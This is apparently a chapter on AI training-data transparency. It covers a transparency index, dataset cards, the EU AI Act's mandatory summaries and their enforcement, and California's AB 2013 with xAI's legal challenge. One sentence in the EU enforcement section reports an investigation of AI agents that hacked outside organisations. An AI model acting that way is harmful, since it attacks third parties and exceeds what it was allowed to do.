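### The 2025 edition

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average overall score had fallen from 58 to 41 out of 100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise states that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. But the fall in the score is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because the researchers had rewritten the index in between. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, nine were unchanged, and many of the rest had become stricter.

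The data scores are even harder to compare, because the researchers replaced the old group of ten indicators. Twelve indicators now cover how a company acquired its data, five cover the data's properties (such as its size and languages), and three cover processing. Some of the new indicators are in one way easier to meet, since a company has to disclose only the five largest sources of each kind rather than all of them. The scores of 34% in 2024 and 31% in 2025 are therefore not evidence of a small decline.

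A few companies' disclosures provide better evidence. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its main model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its newer model. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to help with the index, and only seven of the 23 that Wan and colleagues approached submitted a report.

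The differences between companies are clearer than the trend:

| Company | Acquiring data | Properties of data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | 0% | 0% |

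Without IBM, the average for acquiring data falls from 31% to 25%, and the average for properties falls from 15% to 8%. IBM was also the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, although the press had reported many licensing deals by other developers.

These points measure disclosure, not accuracy, so IBM's score does not prove that it described its data correctly, although it may well have done so. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it.

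The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 29 October 2026) still relied on it for the claim that training data is among the most opaque parts of AI. Releasing a model for download has not solved the problem either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. The same report praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model with its data and training code, so full disclosure is possible.

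### Cost and reward on repositories

Writing a model card takes little time. For the study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face researcher wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. At that rate, one person could document all 42,859 models that lacked a card in about 14 years of full-time work, which is very little for an entire field. A good dataset card would take longer, because somebody has to find out how people collected the data. But the time required can hardly explain why so many card files were completely empty.

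It is uncertain whether adding a model card increases a model's downloads. Liang and colleagues added their 42 cards in two batches, measured how downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and compared this with the change for 92 similar models. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. But downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, slightly less than in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is unconvincing because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving.

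If dataset cards do little to increase downloads, the link between documentation and popularity must mostly have other causes. A well-known dataset often comes from a research group that has already written a paper about it. Its owners also have many users whose questions they would otherwise have to answer individually, while the owner of a dataset that nobody downloads has no readers to write for.

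This differs from selective disclosure in food, where shoppers could learn something about a salad dressing from its missing nutrition label. A missing dataset card mainly indicates that few people use the dataset, and popularity is not a reliable sign of quality, as LAION-5B showed.

Selective disclosure is easier to see within the cards. Their writers describe what a dataset contains and how to load it, which helps attract users, but write little about its faults. Milgrom's salesman did the same when the buyer could take in only some of the facts. The card writers may also have reasons other than dishonesty. In Hugging Face's own user research, people found the limitations section among the hardest to write, and some may not have known what was wrong with their data.

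### Lawsuits and buyers

Writing a document costs a large developer almost nothing compared with training a model. A large developer that wanted to report could find the staff, although one company declined to take part in the 2025 index because its team was too busy. AI21 Labs and Writer are far smaller than Google and OpenAI but disclosed much more about how they acquired their data.

Fear of copyright suits is a better explanation. Wan and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues and Orr argue that legal risk gives developers a reason not to disclose their training data. A list of sources could help an author prove that a company copied a particular book. Anthropic settled one such case with authors for $1.5 billion in 2025.

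Legal risk changes the unravelling argument because it varies between developers, whereas disclosure cost every seller in the five-product market the same 0.75. Developers who trained on the most legally doubtful material have the most to lose by disclosing it, which gives them a second reason to stay silent. Even a developer that believes its training was lawful may prefer not to give evidence to someone who might sue it while courts are still deciding what the law allows.

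Developers give other reasons too. In its response to the index, Google said that disclosing details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Protecting trade secrets is a plausible reason to withhold an exact recipe, but a weaker reason to withhold everything about the languages in the data.

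These reasons don't explain why IBM, which faces the same courts and competitors, disclosed all the information about its data that the index covers. IBM seems to have seen a commercial advantage in disclosure, since its advertising contrasts its models with others trained on "pirated data". In the unravelling story, good sellers behave this way and buyers then turn against the companies that stay silent. But ChatGPT remained enormously popular even though OpenAI earned only one of the 17 points for data acquisition and data properties.

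The type of customer may explain part of the difference. In the 2025 index, the four developers that sold mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models, including data. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the legal risk and has lawyers who can read a list of data sources, while someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday has little use for one. This is suggestive at best, because the group has only four companies and one of them, Amazon, disclosed no more about its data than DeepSeek did. Another company refused to take part, saying that this sort of transparency was not appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses.

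## The European Union's compulsory summary of training content

IBM chose to be open about its training data, but most of its competitors did not. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The requirement also covers models that anyone may download for free.

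The Act's preamble describes the summary as a way to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) adds other readers: researchers, people whose personal data a developer used, and companies that build on the model and want to judge how varied its data was.

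### The template, field by field

The template begins with general information, then covers six kinds of data source and ends with how the developer processed the data. It applies to every stage of training, from initial training on web text to the final adjustments.

| Field | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| General information | The developer, the model, any earlier model it builds on and its EU release date; the types of content, such as text or video, with the size of each in one of three ranges; the latest collection date; the languages |
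| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
| Private datasets | For data licensed from rightsholders, only that it exists and whether it is text, images and so on; for other private data, the names if already public, otherwise a general description |
| Data scraped from the web | The names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers (programs that collect web pages); the dates; the kinds of site; a list of the largest sites |
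| User data | Whether the developer used people's conversations with the model or data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | The AI models whose output the developer trained on |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books the developer scanned |
| Processing | How the developer respected rightsholders' opt-outs and removed illegal content |

Two thresholds determine how much of this is specific. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is:

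0.03 × 10 trillion = 300 billion tokens

A collection of 200,000 books at 150,000 tokens each comes to 30 billion tokens, a tenth of the threshold. Authors might care about that collection more than any other, but the developer would not have to name it.

The second threshold applies to scraped websites. A developer must list the top 10% by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped a million sites would have to name 100,000.

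The template does not specify how to measure the amount of content scraped from each site. Suppose a company scrapes 900 text sites and 100 video sites and must list 100 of them. If it ranks them by file size, all 100 could be video sites, because video files are so large, and no newspaper would appear. If it ranks each type separately, it would list 90 text sites and 10 video sites. Presumably to prevent the first result, the template calls for a list that is "representative" across types of content, but it does not explain how to compile one.

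A developer can also avoid the list altogether by taking its web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's free web archive. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so the developer has to name the archive but none of the sites in it.

### Trade secrets and other omissions

The preamble says the Commission should take account of trade secrets, and the Commission does so mainly by asking for less detail in the template about private sources than public ones. It reasoned that rightsholders who signed a licence already know about it. Developers do not have to disclose individual works or the proportions in which they mixed their sources. If a site is not on the list, the Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped it, but this is voluntary.

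The template covers data quality in much less detail than a datasheet. It has no questions about gaps, errors or unsuitable uses, and it requires developers to describe the demographic or regional make-up of the data only where that information is readily available and relevant. A developer could complete every field without mentioning anything like the hospital tokens on the X-rays. The law therefore requires much more of the documentation that matters most to copyright holders than of the documentation that matters to engineers.

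Open Future, a European digital policy group, had worked with Mozilla on a more demanding template. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Open Future recognised its list of data sources in the official template but complained that the Commission had diluted the detail under pressure from industry. The two organisations had wanted exact data sizes, more information about licensed data, and the top 5% of sites or 100,000 sites for each type of content. Open Future also predicted that developers would answer the question about illegal content with stock phrases about appropriate filtering. Mozilla also thought the official template fell short in many respects, though it partly reflected Mozilla's recommendations.

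The size ranges are nearly useless for large models. The top range for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared the summaries available by about mid-July 2026 and found Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all in that range, along with SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. A few more ranges above 10 trillion would separate them without revealing how any developer trains its models.

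### Deadlines and fines

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before the duty began. They may leave out information about these models that they can no longer find, or could find only with disproportionate effort, but they must explain why. Open Future warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

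A developer must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If the developer trains the model further on new data that changes the summary, it must publish an update every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is:

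0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million

The AI Office can still fine a company with an annual turnover of €20 million up to €15 million, three-quarters of that turnover, though the fine may be much smaller.

### The year without enforcement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began. Its documentation described the training data in one sentence, as public information from the internet and information from partners, users, trainers and researchers. Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models followed later that year, each with a short passage on training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) pointed out that all three companies had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and by signing had explicitly acknowledged the duty.

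Open Future suggested that each company was waiting for another to publish first, and that they might be reluctant to admit they all trained on much the same thing, namely everything publicly available. In January 2026 the Commission was questioning whether the leading companies' vague disclosures complied, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Google and OpenAI told a reporter that month they were still working to understand the requirements.

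The audit by Blankvoort and colleagues found that the duty had achieved little by 12 January 2026. Because the EU keeps no register of summaries, they used search engines and AI search tools, then looked by hand through model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found no summaries. The wider search turned up five documents. Four were from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish volunteer project SpeakLeash and Bria AI, a company that trains image generators on licensed pictures. The fifth was a Microsoft file that resembled the template but did not mention the law.

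They assessed each document on 242 criteria, such as whether it gave both the developer's name and its contact details. They scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to the more important ones. The results add up to one score for transparency (clear, complete, consistent and correct information) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand that information). One researcher scored each document and another checked the result, so nobody measured how closely two people scoring separately would have agreed.

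The scoring rewards developers for filling in optional fields and leaves out fields that do not apply, so a developer that did no scraping loses no points for naming no websites. This is fair, but it means a high grade reflects how well a developer completed the form rather than how much outsiders learned from it. Bria got 87% for transparency even though it used only licensed data, about which the template asks for hardly any detail.

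### Apertus and Phi-4

The best and worst of the five documents were the summary for Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative's open language model, and Microsoft's file for Phi-4. Their transparency scores were:

| Part of the summary | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 87% | 87% |
| General information | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
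| Scraped data | 100% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic data and other sources | 100% | 9% |
| Processing | 100% | 52% |
| Overall | 93% | 33% |

Microsoft and the Swiss team scored almost the same on the first two lines. Microsoft's document was readable, had plausible headings, and identified the model about as well as the Swiss team's did. The scores differ on the parts of the template that cover the data.

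The Swiss team gave the required details of its public datasets. It answered "no" to questions about commercial licences, crawling the web itself and using customers' data, and marked the fields that did not apply. A rightsholder can learn from these answers that the team collected nothing directly and that the public datasets are the next place to look. The summary lost a few points for including material that did not answer the question.

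Microsoft's file had almost nothing on public datasets. Asked whether it had trained on public data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Any law-abiding company could give that answer, whatever data it used. The file left out the questions on the sources and uses of personal data, so a reader could not tell whether Microsoft had used any. It earned no points for scraped data and about half the points for processing.

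Microsoft had some excuse, since it first released Phi-4 in December 2024 and did not have to publish a summary for it until August 2027. But the document it chose to publish beside the model looked enough like the legally required summary that a reader could easily have mistaken it for one.

### From five summaries to 80

The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued the search. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count five days after enforcement began. Its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has the latest figures.

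| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Found | Models judged to lack a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Blankvoort and colleagues | 5 summaries | not counted |
| Mid-July | Maynard | 11 models with summaries | not counted |
| 7 August | AI Accountability Lab | 39 summaries | 20 |
| Early December | AI Accountability Lab | 80 summaries | 46 |

Most of the big developers published only when fines were close. In early March the auditors knew of no summary from any leading developer. By mid-July Maynard had found some from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August the lab had found summaries from those three as well. Maynard's count was incomplete, since it left out Bria's summary from January, so the jump from 11 to 39 is partly due to a more thorough search. Even so, the legal duty produced only five summaries in its first five months.

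The doubling since August is less impressive, because the number of models in the count has doubled too. If each summary stands for one model, the shares covered are:

7 August: 39 ÷ (39 + 20) = 0.66, or 66%

December: 80 ÷ (80 + 46) = 0.63, or 63%

These shares are rough, since some summaries cover several models. In August the lab also planned to start requiring separate summaries for closely related models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would lengthen the missing list. The count also overstates coverage in other ways. Nine of the 80 summaries are for older models in Microsoft's Phi series. These summaries are still ungraded and were not due until 2027. Without them the December share is 61%. The missing list also contains no Chinese models, although the lab complained in August that Alibaba, Baidu and others were releasing models without summaries. Coverage has probably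 stayed at around 60%, or somewhat less, since enforcement began.

In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary the lab could find. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since joined it. Companies have been slower to fill gaps for earlier models. Anthropic has published a summary for every Claude model on the tracker from Opus 4.7 onwards, but the lab found none for six earlier models released after the duty began. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries. It publishes documents for whole families of models, so Google and the lab may partly disagree about what an existing document covers.

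The law has led companies to disclose information that they had not disclosed voluntarily. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero on data in the 2025 transparency index, and all three now have summaries. Compulsory nutrition panels similarly extended disclosure to the fattiest salad dressings. However, the lab could find no summary for any of the four IBM models on its list, although IBM had the best data score in the index. IBM may have published the information in another form, but a developer that discloses information in its own format does not necessarily complete a standard one.

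### Grades of small and large developers

The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by early December. The 13 transparency grades of B+ or better went to nine developers. Most of the nine are small European companies or public projects, and none is among the largest AI companies.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
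| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| SpeakLeash | 1 | B+ | C+ |
| Amazon | 1 | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| Midjourney | 1 | D | D+ |

The comparison somewhat favors the small developers. Maynard notes that the forms for Apertus, SmolLM3 and SpeakLeash's Bielik all have "no" for licensed data, crawling and user data, so large parts of the form do not apply to them. A company that uses all six kinds of source has more to explain and more ways to lose points. The grades are also the lab's own judgment, and a C does not mean a company has broken the law.

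But most of the faults the lab described in August had little to do with complexity. Most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, though each version contains different pages. Mistral did not name its crawlers, and website owners need the names to block them. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a particular method to filter illegal content. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, the reason LAION-5B had been taken offline. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page, away from its other documents about the model.

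The most serious omission was the list of websites. The lab found that no developer had named the sites it scraped, although the template requires this of any developer that runs its own crawlers. Without these lists, publishers cannot learn from the summaries whether a company copied their articles. Open Future's theory also remains untested, because only such lists could show whether the big companies all use the same sites.

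Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can produce a good summary, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing about cost, but fear of copyright suits was probably always the bigger obstacle.

The summaries still contain a few facts that the earlier one-paragraph descriptions left vague. OpenAI states in its GPT-5.5 summary that it trained on data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Meta also answers "yes" to the question about user data. Every developer has to answer this question, so a reader can compare these answers with the "no" from Apertus. But no outside party confirms the answers, and the template does not require developers to report how much of each source they used.

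### The AI Office's first steps

The AI Office can demand documents, examine models, order corrections and, in serious cases, ask a company to withdraw a model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". The office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether the developer trained on a particular work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

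The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not simple to answer. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then.

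More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said these requests went to developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, including how they prevent theft of their models. She did not name the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

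Companies must answer these requests. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply, separately from any fine for the missing summary. In December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker still described the office as investigating compliance with the summary rule.

The Commission's best-known later step was its investigation, under way in October, of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called it the first test of enforcement. The AI Office may give such incidents priority over incomplete training summaries, as the FDA gave contaminated food priority over vitamin figures.

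The EU has a much smaller job than the FDA had with its roughly 257,000 labels, since the lab's tracker covers only about 126 models. A few officials could read every summary within weeks and write to each company that had left out its list of websites. They could not tell from the summaries alone whether the answers were true, but the most obvious failures so far are answers left blank.

### Data rules for high-risk systems

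The AI Act has separate data rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. These rules are closer to what "Datasheets for Datasets" proposed. Developers must use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must examine it for biases that could harm people. They must also record where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it. The Act uses the word "datasheets" for part of this record, but the record is for regulators and does not have to be public.

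These rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

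## California's AB 2013: a duty without a standard form

On 1 January 2026, five months after the EU, California began requiring AI developers to publish information about their training data. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) covers much of the same information as the EU's rules, but it gives developers no template and names no agency to enforce it.

### Who must publish, and what

The law applies to generative AI, which produces content such as text, images, video or audio. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines a developer as anyone, including an individual or a state agency, who builds such a system for the public or substantially changes one. Retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial change if it materially changes how the system performs. Developers must post the documentation on their own website before Californians can use the system, even if it is free.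 The duty also covers systems released since 1 January 2022. The law has no general exemption for small companies or for models that anyone may download (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

| Subject | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Origin | The sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them; the period of collection |
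| Contents | The number of data points, which may be a range; the types of data |
| Rights and privacy | Whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent; personal information; aggregate information about consumers |
| Use | How the datasets serve the system's purpose; whether and why the developer cleaned or altered them; when the developer first used them; whether it used synthetic data |

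The law exempts only systems used solely for security, systems used solely to fly aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

Five of the twelve topics require only a yes or no answer. None covers what is missing from the data, what it is unsuitable for or which groups of people it describes. This is surprising because Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, became interested in the issue after hearing doctors discuss AI that helps dispense medication, according to KQED's *The Legislature’s Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*. She compared the problem to a drug trial that had tested only white suburban men. Under the final law, the developer of a medical chatbot can address every topic without mentioning whose records it used, and the law does not apply to medical systems that only make predictions.

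### Enforcement through the Unfair Competition Law

AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. Legislators expected enforcement to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over business practices that break other laws. Shoppers have also used that law against food companies, and the state attorney general can use it to seek up to $2,500 per violation. The state's Department of Justice has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosures, according to Popular AI.

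The size of the threat depends on how a court counts violations, which AB 2013 does not specify. Suppose a company has published nothing about ten models. If each model is one violation, the most it can owe is:

10 × $2,500 = $25,000

That is trivial for a large developer. If the court instead treated each of a million Californian users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A range that wide is hard to plan around, though a company that expects the lower figure has little to fear.

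Private parties can sue too, but Shen and colleagues think few will. A novelist would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure rather than by the copying of a book, and could win only a court order or the return of money, much less than a copyright suit offers. Shen and colleagues add that a developer might rationally break AB 2013 rather than publish evidence that would help a copyright suit succeed.

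### From "a description" to "a high-level summary"

The bill Irwin introduced on 31 January 2024 required "a description of each dataset" (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2024) and listed six topics. Over the next eight months, legislators doubled the number of topics and made most of the original ones vaguer.

| | January 2024 | June 2024 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI in general | AI in general | Generative AI |
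| Main duty | A description of each dataset | A high-level summary of the datasets | The same as in June |
| Contents | A clear definition of each category of data | The same, with formats and sample values | The types of data |
| Dates of use | First and last | First and last | First |
| Cleaning | Not included | A description | Whether the developer did any, and why |

BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and IBM, objected early. It told legislators that describing each dataset would be "unduly burdensome" and might expose trade secrets. It pointed out that a company adapting someone else's model might not know what data the original developer had used. It also argued that the information would be of little use to consumers, since the source and date of a dataset would not tell them how the system might affect them.

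The California Chamber of Commerce, speaking for a wider coalition, argued that a developer's choice of datasets "is itself proprietary". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill "stifles competition" and that the phrase "including, but not limited to" left companies unsure what else they had to publish. Other opponents wanted the bill to cover only high-risk AI.

In its analysis, *AB 2013* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements modest and rejected several of these objections, including a request to rule out private lawsuits. But it accepted the objection about trade secrets. It reasoned that a competitor could combine facts that might each be harmless alone to work out exactly which data a company had used. It therefore proposed replacing the description of each dataset with "a high-level summary" of them all.

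This was a reasonable worry, but the remedy went further than necessary. The committee could have kept separate entries for the largest datasets and allowed ranges for their sizes. A single summary of all datasets lets a developer state that some of its data is licensed and some is personal without saying whether the two overlap.

The later decision to limit the bill to generative AI also changed its purpose. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill because employers use AI to decide whom to hire, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024). Software that only scores job applicants is not generative, so the bill no longer covered the federation's main example. Opponents had asked for a law limited to high-risk systems, but the final law is limited by type of technology. It applies to generative systems even when the risk is low, and it may not cover software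 that rejects job applications.

The Assembly passed the bill 56 to 8 in May. The final version passed the Assembly 75 to 0 and the Senate 38 to 0, according to Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*.

One supporter, the campaign group Oakland Privacy, had warned that unless the bill specified a format, companies would publish documents so technical that they were "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer". The group was right about the missing format, but the first disclosures were easy to understand and contained very little information, even for an engineer.

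### What OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI published

All four companies have posted disclosures, including xAI, which is suing to overturn the law. OpenAI lists its sources as "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic uses similar categories and adds that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler. Neither company names any dataset, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). xAI also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties. Google covers its generative AI in products from Search to YouTube in one brief statement, so readers cannot tell how the data differs between products.

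The answers on copyright are no more specific. Google writes that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright", and that it uses them under licences or "pursuant to law". OpenAI and Anthropic also state that their data may include copyrighted material. But the law requires developers to say whether it does. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes an article or takes a photograph, so any developer that trains on ordinary web pages could answer yes. Even that answer would be nearly useless to a photographer, because it would be the same for almost every large model.

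Google acknowledges that some of its datasets contain personal data. OpenAI writes that it takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets". Anthropic explains that web pages may incidentally contain personal information, and says it does not use this information to identify people. None of these statements would help someone find out whether a company had trained on their old blog.

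Shen and colleagues judged Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three they examined. It follows the twelve topics in order, while OpenAI's is a short narrative. OpenAI includes one concrete fact, that it began collecting data around 2018.

Jason Haas, a California lawyer, had predicted much of this in *Scouting the battlefield* (Haas, 2025). He asked whether a company could comply by listing its sources without linking them to datasets. If so, a developer that bought all its data through a broker might name only the broker. But Haas thought courts were at least as likely to demand more, because the legislature wanted transparency and the twelve topics are a minimum.

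In Europe, most developers at least named Common Crawl on the standard form, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic named no dataset in their Californian documents. This difference is the best evidence that California's missing template matters. Larger fines and later deadlines may explain some of it, but a form with a space for dataset names makes them harder to leave out.

### xAI's trade-secret and vagueness claims

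On 29 December 2025, three days before the duty began, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In its complaint, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without paying for it, and a trade secret can be property. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that a claim over a taken trade secret depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect to keep the information secret. AB 2013 reaches back to 2022, which helps xAI's claim because the company could not have known about the duty to disclose when it assembled its earlier datasets. California's other main AI transparency law, SB 53, lets developers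 black out trade secrets, but AB 2013 does not.

An older case also favours xAI. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to report each cigarette brand's ingredients in order of weight, so that the state could publish them. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that this would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. But the Massachusetts law required something close to a recipe, whereas the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a developer can respond to AB 2013 without revealing anything a competitor could use.

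xAI also argues that terms such as "high-level summary" and "dataset" are too vague for a company to know what it must publish. This sits awkwardly with the first claim, since a company that cannot tell what the law requires will struggle to prove that it requires trade secrets. xAI could reply that the uncertainty itself does the damage, because a cautious company must disclose more than it may need to. That would be more persuasive if any of the big developers had done so.

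### Milk, meat and compelled speech

The third claim could affect many more laws. The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak, and xAI argues that this includes being forced to describe how it builds Grok, its chatbot. Much depends on which of three tests the courts apply:

| Test | What the state must show |
|---|---|
| Zauderer | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate interest, and not unduly burdensome |
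| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is not much broader than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule serves a compelling interest and fits it tightly |

The first test is named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer. His advertisement promised clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Businesses have argued ever since that the easy test applies only when a disclosure corrects a misleading advertisement.

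Food companies brought several of the cases that tested this argument. Vermont required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, although the FDA had found no significant difference between that milk and milk from untreated cows. In 1996 a federal appeals court blocked the law, holding that consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough reason to compel speech.

*American Meat Institute v. USDA* reached the opposite result in 2014. USDA required labels on cuts of meat to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat companies objected that no one was being deceived. The full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Zauderer test can also apply when the government has reasons other than preventing deception. It found several, including the long history of origin labels, shoppers' demonstrated interest in where their food came from, and the information's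 usefulness during a disease outbreak.

The origin label on meat is the closest food precedent for AB 2013, because it describes where a product came from, not how good it is. Similarly, a list of training sources does not show whether a chatbot gives good answers. The meat decision suggests that a government can sometimes require this kind of information, but the milk decision suggests that it needs a better reason than consumer curiosity.

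The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also extended the Zauderer test beyond preventing deception in a 2019 case about sugary drinks. But it blocked San Francisco's health warning because the city had not justified requiring the warning to fill 20% of each advertisement. A summary on a developer's own website is much less intrusive than such a warning.

xAI has two useful precedents of its own. In 2015 a panel of the same Washington court refused to apply the easy test to companies' public reports on minerals from war zones, because these were not advertisements or product labels. AB 2013's summaries are not clearly either. And in 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X, Musk's social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Those reports involved opinions on contested subjects. The size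 and source of a dataset are much more like the birthplace of a steer.

### The March ruling and the November argument

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had the right to sue, partly because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law* explains. But he found the trade-secret claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

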